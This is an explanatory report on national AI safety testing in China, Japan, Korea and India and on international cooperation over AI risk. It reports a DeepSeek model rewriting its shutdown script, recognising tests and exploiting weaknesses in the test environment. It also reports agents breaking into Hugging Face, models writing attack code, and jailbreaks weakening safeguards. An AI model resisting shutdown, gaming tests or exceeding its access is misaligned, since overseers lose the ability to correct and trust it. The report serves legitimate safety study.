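Many teams outside the United States start by translating an English benchmark, which saves work but keeps the original builders' choice of harms. Even a perfect Korean translation of an American bias test has no questions about people from Jeolla, a south-western region that other Koreans have long looked down on.

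KoBBQ (2024), from researchers at KAIST and Naver, is a well-adapted Korean version of BBQ, an American test of whether models fall back on stereotypes. The team translated the questions that also made sense in Korea, changed the target group in those where Koreans hold the same stereotype about different people, and dropped the rest. They added four kinds of bias that matter in Korea: region of origin, education, family structure and political views. They also used a large survey to check that Koreans recognise the stereotypes. KoBBQ has 268 templates, which produce 76,048 questions.

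A question in this style might describe two job applicants, one from a famous university in Seoul and one from a small provincial college, and ask which of them failed the aptitude test. Nothing in the text settles it, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds a sentence that does settle it, to see whether the model accepts the facts when they contradict the stereotype. For the unsettled version, the bias score is:

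bias score = (answers that follow the stereotype − answers that reverse it) ÷ all answers

Two invented models, each with 100 answers, show why the score is needed as well as accuracy:

| | "Unknown" (correct) | Follows the stereotype | Reverses it | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0 |

The models are wrong equally often, but only Model A's mistakes are biased against graduates of provincial colleges. Real models' results on KoBBQ differed clearly from their results on a machine translation of BBQ, so a Korean company that relied on the translation could misjudge its own product. On JBBQ, a Japanese adaptation of BBQ, open Japanese models with more parameters answered more questions correctly but had higher bias scores, because their remaining mistakes were more one-sided.

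### China: invented facts and attack code

CAICT runs China's most regularly updated official benchmark. One of its tests measured how often models hallucinate, meaning that they invent facts or contradict what the user has given them. All 15 models had a hallucination rate above 10%, though ChinAI notes that the rates varied widely. For models that also handle images or sound, CAICT puts the rate above 30%.

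Testers look for contradictions by comparing an answer with the user's own material, so a summary that misstates a date in a contract fails even if the date is plausible. The failure rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so a 10% rate doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers is false. CAICT acknowledges that different organisations' tests use different methods and data and are hard to compare.

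In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

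These results also show that CAICT still tests for more than hallucination. Jeffrey Ding had concluded from the updates published in early 2025 that it had narrowed its testing to that problem, but he withdrew the conclusion in ChinAI after he found the coding tests. The coding results are stronger evidence of attention to misuse than of attention to loss of control, because they include nothing comparable to the power-seeking questions in CAICT's 2024 benchmark.

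CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so a company choosing a coding model may not be able to find out which models did badly. It does name some models. Working with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 wrote out before answering involved sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk". CAICT says Chinese benchmarks mainly test whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. That fairly describes much official testing in China, but not the tests that Chinese researchers have built outside the ministries.

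Chinese companies disclose much less. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and only nine had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing them. The count also seems to give minor variants the same weight as flagship models, which makes the percentage lower than it would be for the most capable models alone.

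### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to compare catastrophic risks across developers. The first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covered models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI tests the models on existing benchmarks. Some measure capability, such as knowledge of cyberattacks, and others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request. Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a risk index in each of four areas. The next table shows how much the highest risk index in each area rose over the year before the report, with one of the findings behind each rise.

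| Area | Rise in the highest risk index | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | The best score on a set of hacking-competition tasks rose from 25 to 40 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures |
| Chemical risks | 17% | Only 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Loss of control | 50% | 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty |

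Models that reason before answering were much more capable than the others but no safer, so they made up most of the models that combined high capability with low safety. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices. Differences among the other families did not follow the developer's nationality. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models became riskier and then safer in three of the areas, while the loss-of-control index of xAI's Grok rose sharply.

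The loss-of-control figures are the hardest to interpret. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or what it is doing. That makes sense, but an honest model could still take a harmful action and report it truthfully. Refusals measure safeguards against misuse more directly than honesty measures loss-of-control risk, because refusing is the behavior the developer wants.

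In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse requests for attack code and easily check that it does, but have no equally reliable method against deception. In July Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

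The two findings are compatible. If a model's safeguards stay the same while it becomes able to carry out far more of an attack, each safeguard failure becomes more dangerous. The new version may also have changed the tests or the calculation, so the severalfold rise shouldn't be compared directly with the first report's 17–50%.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests a wider range of dangers. Its first round, in 2025, covered seven areas, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests on subjects including cyber offence, manipulation, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory is state-backed and measures this last danger, although the official documents of all four countries set no specific task on self-improving AI.

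The same laboratory and two partners also built PACEbench to make hacking tests more realistic. Many earlier tests gave a model one computer known to be vulnerable. PACEbench puts several computers on a network, doesn't reveal which ones have a weakness, and adds real defences. Seven frontier models solved some of the simple tasks, but none got past the defences, and the team concluded in 2025 that models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion now looks outdated, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

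### An outside test of a DeepSeek model

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most detailed recent example of such testing in China. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee agreed in advance, but it could not review or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compared it with DeepSeek's previous version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

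The model was less capable of doing harm than the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software but could not carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests. It showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over a long period.

Concordia AI ran the tests with and without guardrails, the extra checks that a provider puts around a model. The model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Attackers who adjusted their approach as they went lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

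This matters more for DeepSeek than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without guardrails. A less capable open model can therefore be more dangerous in practice than a more capable closed one.

The 40% figure is uncertain because Concordia AI's records of the shutdown tests often contained signs that the model knew it was in a test. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or treat it as a game with no consequences, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The model also sometimes looked for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though it found few exact shortcuts. Because Concordia AI had access only through DeepSeek's interface, it could not look inside the model for an explanation.

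The report came out after the Future of Life Institute had given DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. One commissioned test is a small change compared with hundreds of releases that have no published results, but it shows that a Chinese developer will pay for tests on loss of control and let outsiders publish an unflattering score.

### Japan: avoiding "safe but inconvenient AI"

J-AISI's main testing tool is its AI Safety Evaluation Environment, free software that it released in September 2025. It turns the institute's guide for developers into tests. The guide has ten headings:

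- toxic output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

Some checks are automatic, and for these J-AISI reuses existing tools such as Britain's Inspect. Others are questions for the company to answer, such as whether it tracks where its data came from.

AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists two outcomes to avoid, unsafe AI and "safe but inconvenient AI", which is so restrictive or expensive that users give up on it. The second is a real danger, since a hospital has little use for a chatbot that refuses every question about drug doses, and its staff may turn to a less careful one. But the companies in the task force that produced the report, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, sell or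 build AI, so they have an interest in how much inconvenience counts as too much.

They complain that there are no agreed pass marks for the tool, so a manager who sees a score can't tell whether the product is good enough to release. They also say that the benefits of safety work are hard to express in money, which makes it hard to get a budget, and that the test data include too little on Japanese concerns such as public morality and risks to particular age groups. One legal expert wanted the results to count as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care. That would give companies a strong reason to run the tests, but also a reason to stop testing once they had passed.

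None of the ten headings is about a system that evades its operators. "Security" covers shutdowns caused by an attacker, not a model that resists shutdown by its owner. The misinformation heading includes manipulation of users, so the guide covers at least one severe risk besides misuse.

Japan's other well-known test set, AnswerCarefully, has 1,800 questions with model answers, all written by hand for Japanese users. On 21 May 2026, J-AISI's director presented JAI-Trust, a project to build a national benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI. Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, contrasts the plan with Britain and the United States, where government bodies developed their own ability to test models. Under the Japanese plan, government and industry would build the benchmark together, and J-AISI would gain the ability to run it and to advise on rules where needed.

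Murakami's slides contain no sample questions or results, but they suggest which dangers have become urgent. She cites Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and says such abilities need practical tests, which Britain already runs. J-AISI also plans to extend its tests from language models to agents and robots. If JAI-Trust follows those plans, it will probably include a proper test for cyberattacks before it includes one for loss of control.

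### Korea: local questions and a testing standard

Korean researchers have built unusually many safety datasets for a single language. After the Lee Luda scandal, they collected offensive comments and biased sentences. A Naver team then made SQuARe (2023), which contains 49,000 sensitive questions based on news headlines, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. AssurAI (2025) covers images, video and audio as well as text. Its 11,480 items are organised by 35 risk factors that experts adapted to Korean society.

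Most of these datasets measure what a model says or shows. They are useful to a company that wants to avoid another Lee Luda, but they don't measure what an agent does with access to a customer's files.

Korea's most influential work on testing may be ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which gives an overview of how to test AI systems but contains no test questions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it on 3 November 2025. Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher at ETRI, proposed it and edited it with Stuart Reid, a specialist in software testing. ETRI calls it the first key international standard for AI testing led by Korea.

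The standard adapts existing rules for testing ordinary software. Testers first identify the risks of a system and spend most effort on the largest. They then check the training data for errors and gaps, and the trained model for accuracy. Three further kinds of test deal with problems typical of AI:

- bias tests compare results for different groups, such as men and women
- adversarial tests use inputs designed to fool the model
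- drift tests check whether a model gets worse after release because the world has changed

A model that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first might pass every test in spring and still fail in winter, when a new strain of flu changes the typical symptoms. A drift test would detect this only if someone kept running it. The standard grew out of Korean projects on testing AI in medical devices.

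The standard gives companies and regulators a shared procedure, and ETRI expects it to help with checks under Korea's AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act. It doesn't supply a benchmark or a pass mark for any particular risk. It took five years to complete, and chatbots became a mass product in that time. ETRI is now working on a standard for red-teaming, due in December 2027, and related standards cover text generators and benchmarks. Red-teaming could be used to look for loss of control, but the kinds of test listed so far deal mainly with reliability, bias and attackers.

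### India: caste, gender and many languages

Indian tests concentrate on biases that American benchmarks leave out. Indian-BhED (2023), from researchers at Oxford, gives a model a choice between a sentence with a common stereotype about caste or religion and one that reverses it. Older GPT models preferred the stereotype in 63–79% of the caste examples. Newer models have not necessarily improved. MIT Technology Review tested GPT-5 on 105 of the sentences in 2025, and the model chose the stereotype in 80 of them (76%). For example, it would call a clever man a Brahmin and a sewage cleaner a Dalit.

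BharatBBQ (2025), from IIT Bombay, adapts the American BBQ for India, as KoBBQ did for Korea. It covers 13 social categories in eight languages: Hindi, English, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese. The team wrote 49,108 questions in one language, then translated and checked them, which gave 392,864 in all. Models were often more biased in the Indian languages than in English, so an English test would underestimate the problem for most Indians.

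These benchmarks mostly test models outside any particular use, but the harm depends on how a model is used. A government-funded audit of farming advice comes closer to testing a real product. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are to build a public benchmark of gender bias in language models for agriculture, according to the Press Information Bureau.

The announcement doesn't describe the method, but the auditors could ask the same question about a failing tomato crop twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compare the answers. If the model suggests loans and machinery to the man and kitchen gardens to the woman, it is treating them differently. Other cases are harder because men's and women's circumstances differ. Many Indian women farm land that is registered in a man's name, so advice that assumes the farmer owns the land may be useless to them even if the model gives everyone the same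 answer.

### Joint tests in several languages

Japan and Korea also test models with other countries' safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise, a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1, in November 2024. The second exercise is the most useful for comparing languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Singapore led it and that Japan, Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Britain and the European Union took part.

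The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). An AI judge scored the answers, and people who knew each language checked them.

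The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm, and they were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The AI judge's reliability varied too. This is a problem for every multilingual benchmark, because a low score in Korean might mean that the model is less safe in Korean or that the judge is less accurate in Korean. For instance, a model may open with a polite warning and then answer the harmful question, and a judge that gives the warning too much weight will count the response as a refusal. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human markers and translations that fit the local culture, much as the KoBBQ team had.

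The third exercise, in 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Singapore led one part, on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. The same countries took part and used a mix of open and closed models. They were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking them, so the results are little help in judging which models are safe. An agent can pass a test for the wrong reason. If it fails to send a fraudulent payment because it couldn't find the right button, a simple test counts that as safe, but a more capable version may find the button. Testers have to read through the agent's steps to tell whether it refused or just failed.

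China and India, the two countries with the most users, did not take part in these exercises, although the second one included Mandarin and Telugu.

### Severe risks: tested or only mentioned

In the next table, "tested" means that an organisation in the country has tested models for the danger and has at least disclosed that the test exists. "Mentioned" means that the danger appears only in official documents.

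| Severe risk | China | Japan | Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | Tested | Mentioned |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Tested | Mentioned | Tested (biological) | No test found |
| Loss of control | Tested | Mentioned | Tested (agents) | Mentioned |
| Self-improving AI | Tested | No test found | No test found | No test found |

Much of the work in China's column on biology, loss of control and self-improvement comes from two organisations, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT's published results cover only the first of the four risks. If Concordia AI lost its funding, China's coverage would look much more like Korea's.

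Japan's entry for loss of control is based on the G7 code of conduct that it helped to write, which warns of models that copy themselves. J-AISI's tool checks whether a system withholds information about terrorism, but a refusal doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards. Korea's entries are based on the work of Korea AISI's six evaluators. India is developing a tool, Anvil, to find weaknesses in AI systems, but it doesn't measure whether a model can attack other systems. India still relies on tests done abroad to measure that and the other severe risks in the models it imports, and few of those tests use Indian languages.

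## The record of international cooperation

Researchers in Japan, Korea, China and India study different risks, but these differences don't determine which countries work together on AI safety. Testers in both China and Britain look for signs of loss of control, but the two countries don't run joint tests. Japan does run joint tests with Britain, although its national AI plan sets no task on that risk. Participation also varies with the kind of cooperation. Scientists from all four countries contribute to joint reports, a smaller group of countries tests models together, and governments have mostly agreed to keep talking.

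### What the scientists agreed on

All four countries nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a respected foreign-policy think tank, cited the report in a May 2026 essay arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI has become a global issue. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the essay in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But advising on such a survey commits participants to little, because it can simply record that experts disagree.

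It is harder to agree on what to study next, because that puts some topics ahead of others. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out the result of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its third lead writer works for Concordia AI in Beijing. It singles out three priorities as critical after the past year's developments:

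- preventing misuse, especially cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and help with biological or chemical weapons, and limiting the damage when prevention fails
- making open-weight models safer, since they are only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones
- testing and controlling models that resist oversight, for example by recognising a test and behaving differently

The contributors also made "societal resilience" a separate field of research. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders so that someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still can't buy the materials.

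The report covers the oversight of automated AI development as part of its discussion of loss of control. Frontier developers now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, and people may struggle to check whether that supervision works. The four countries' official plans include no specific task on self-improving AI, but the contributors to this agenda include staff of J-AISI, Korea AISI and China's CAICT, and an official from India's IT ministry. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers.

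China was far better represented than the other three countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work there, including Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, and none works in Japan, Korea or India. The main list of contributors has 14 people from Chinese organisations, two each from Korean and Indian ones, and one from Japan. Nobody on it worked for the American government, although Britain's safety institute and the EU's AI Office were both represented. The list also had nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, a serious gap in an agenda that gives so much attention to open-weight models.

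The agreement partly reflects who attended, since people who travel to a meeting on AI safety already think the subject deserves funding. None of the three critical priorities concerns bias or unequal access, which many Indian researchers study. Only two of the more than 100 contributors were from Indian organisations, so it is hard to know whether India's researchers would have ranked the topics the same way.

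### A testing network without China

The institutes that test models together belong to a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Japan, Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya, Canada, France, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

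Members with different worries can easily cooperate on measurement. Japan can test models for unsafe answers in Japanese while Britain tests them for hacking ability, and both gain from better scoring methods. The second and third joint exercises covered only subjects that no member is likely to object to, and neither was about loss of control. The members seem to have dealt with their different priorities by leaving the most contested subject to national programmes.

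China is not a member of the network. Its counterpart body, CnAISDA, doesn't test models, so it is poorly suited to a network devoted to testing. That only partly explains China's absence, because some of CnAISDA's members do test models, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT staff helped write the Singapore agenda with people from the Japanese, Korean and British institutes, so Chinese testers can evidently work with the network's members on a document. Joint testing requires more trust because the partners have to exchange prompts and tools, some of which would help an attacker.

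The network can study many Chinese models without China's help because their developers publish the weights. But without Chinese partners, it has no obvious way to see a Chinese model before release or learn how its developer trained it.

India was not a founding member either. The obstacle may be mostly administrative, since India is still setting up its safety institute and so has few testers to send.

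### How much American and Chinese documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024. The documents include laws, official policies, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers read them line by line in the original languages and marked each passage that described a risk or a way of governing AI. They left out international declarations because a government may write those to please foreigners.

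They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong if the two countries' documents agreed consistently, moderate if the documents agreed in part but with notable differences, and weak if they differed fundamentally in understanding or emphasis. Overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. It was strong for concern about systems that tell their users too little, and the study also found common ground on unreliable systems, consulting many kinds of stakeholders and using AI itself to improve safety.

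These grades measure agreement in writing, which can hide different aims. For example, American guidance treats transparency as a basis for holding someone accountable, while China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms use the idea in a slightly different context. The sample also had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Two authors graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the study includes no statistic for how often they agreed.

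The study is also not fully independent of the other evidence for agreement. Three of its eight authors contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and one of them, Stephen Clare, works on the International AI Safety Report. Much of the evidence that cooperation is possible comes from a fairly small group of people who favour it.

The documents in the study had already shown common ground between the United States and China on AI risk, but this did not lead to sustained talks. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and later agreed that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years after the Geneva meeting.

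### Talks between the United States and China

The silence between the United States and China ended when Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026 and the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China didn't say in its official announcement what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had a wider aim before the visit. He wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off".

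China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States later that month. Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

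The United States and China use different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statements still call it AI. The difference would matter if the Americans meant only future systems far beyond human ability, because they could then refuse to discuss deepfakes if the Chinese side raised them. But Bessent uses "SI" for AI systems in general, so the new term may be only branding.

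It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen at which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards announced one agreement on AI, that people should always take part in decisions about major military actions. There seem to be no reports of a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

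US and Chinese trade officials, by contrast, held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on 13 November and planned a meeting of a working group on farming. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both governments may prefer to start with easy subjects such as farm products, which could also build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

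The military agreement extends the earlier one on nuclear weapons and covers how armies use AI. Both countries could comply fully without funding any research on whether models obey their operators. The incident channel is closer to AI safety, but it is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning.

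If an American company's agents broke out of a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, Washington might have only hours to tell Beijing. It would have to admit that the company had lost control of its agents and persuade Chinese officials that this was not an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS warned before the May visit that a malfunction could look deliberate. Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, comparing the US-China channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and noting that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for giving notice.

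### The Shanghai organization and the Paris Call

China has also founded its own organization, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, signed the agreement to create it on 16 July 2026. Under that agreement, the organization should make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it as a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance.

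Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founders alongside China. Japan, Korea and India are not on that partial list. If India has stayed out, its rivalry with China and its wish to speak for the Global South itself are the more plausible reasons. Different priorities are an unlikely reason, because Indian officials also argue that developing countries need access to AI before they can help govern it.

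The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on misuse and on risks from autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to share information on serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

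Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, none in East or South Asia, and says the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Japan therefore most likely joined after Canada published its list. Korea, India, China and the United States are on neither list, though Bessent took part in the meeting. Korea's absence is odd, since the declaration builds on the company commitments from the Seoul summit.

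Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the Paris meeting online and named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also wants Japan to host an AI summit soon. As in the Hiroshima process, Japanese diplomacy is ahead of Japanese research on loss of control.

| Country | Advisers to the International AI Safety Report | Contributors to the Singapore Consensus | Testing network | World AI Cooperation Organization | Paris Call |
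|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | 1 | Member | Not on Xinhua's partial list | On the longer list |
| Korea | Yes | 2 | Member | Not on Xinhua's partial list | Not listed |
| China | Yes | 14, plus 5 on the steering committee | Not a member | Founder | Not listed |
| India | Yes | 2 | Not a founding member | Not on Xinhua's partial list | Not listed |

The memberships in the table match the countries' alliances better than their research priorities. Of the four countries, China has the most tests for loss of control, but it did not sign a declaration that names the risk, while Japan did. Japan and Korea are American allies and joined a network that the United States helped to found, and China leads an organization whose known members include Russia. Alliances don't explain everything, since neither Korea nor the United States signed in Paris.

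### Chips, trade and distrust

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy, that it requires a licence, and that few orders had come in. Such limits may leave Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests, but they probably affect cooperation mainly because each new restriction gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American talk of AI risk is another way to hold China back.

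The AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so a tariff dispute could also stop the AI talks. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

The US and Chinese governments also disagree about international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the second Trump administration as avoiding the word "safety", and quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future.

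None of these obstacles comes from what researchers in either country study. The United States would still restrict chip exports if every laboratory in Beijing and California had the same research agenda. Rivals can still cooperate. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the rivalry is itself a reason to cooperate, because the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become unless they share some guardrails.

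### Does cooperation need a shared view of the worst risks?

One view is that countries can't cooperate for long unless they fear the same things. If one government fears that AI will escape human control and another mainly fears fake videos, neither has much reason to pay for protection against what the other fears.

So far, countries have not needed a shared view of AI risks to work together, and agreeing on one on paper has not been enough to make them do so. The members of the testing network have different priorities but have completed three joint exercises. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises the possibility of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, but steady cooperation has not followed.

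But governments have so far agreed to nothing that demands much of them. Joint tests take some staff time, and the Paris Call lets developers decide when outside testing is "appropriate". An agreement to delay a powerful model or limit its training would demand far more, because a company could lose billions and a country could lose its lead. A government that, like CAICT, saw loss of control as a lower priority would probably refuse to delay a model because of that risk, but it might accept a delay to fix a dangerous hacking ability. The argument could therefore still prove right about agreements this demanding, which nobody has put into practice.

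Even modest agreements need some shared definitions. In an incident channel, each side has to know what the other considers serious. If a Chinese agent rewrites its shutdown script in a closed test and harms nobody, this would count as a sign of loss of control under TC260's framework, but an American official might see only a failed test. The countries need a common list of events that call for a warning, even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

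### Are narrow common interests enough?

Several Chinese experts have given up on broad agreement and recommend starting small. Xiao calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She proposes technical exchanges on safety tests, joint or parallel exercises based on hypothetical crises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Her centre's glossary is an early example of work on terminology. Cai would limit cooperation to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control in autonomous systems. She insists that the exchange be mutual, with China not simply fitted into risk assessments designed in Washington.

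The leaders' agreement on an incident channel, four months after Trump's visit, is the best evidence for this approach. But nobody has said publicly how the channel would work, which also shows how easily a narrow agreement can stall.

Cyber misuse may be a worse starting point for cooperation than it seems. The US and Chinese governments both want to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals, but each suspects the other of using them. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that an American lead was the best defence. Sharing tests of hacking ability would also be sensitive, because a good test contains realistic attacks and its results show what a country's models can do. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. For example, the two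 sides could compare methods for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, without exchanging any hacking tasks.

Open-weight models create a similar difficulty. Bessent wants to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, but several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Cai warns against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. Cooperation is easier on subjects such as screening DNA orders and keeping child sexual abuse images out of training data. The Singapore Consensus includes both, and neither the United States nor China would give up a military advantage by working on them.

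A narrow agreement between the United States and China would also leave out most of the countries that use their models. If an American company's agent damaged an Indian government portal, the incident channel would give the US government no reason to tell India's. Cai wants the Global South to have a part in AI governance for similar reasons. The Paris Call could bring more countries into the exchange of warnings, but of Japan, Korea and India, only Japan seems to have signed it.
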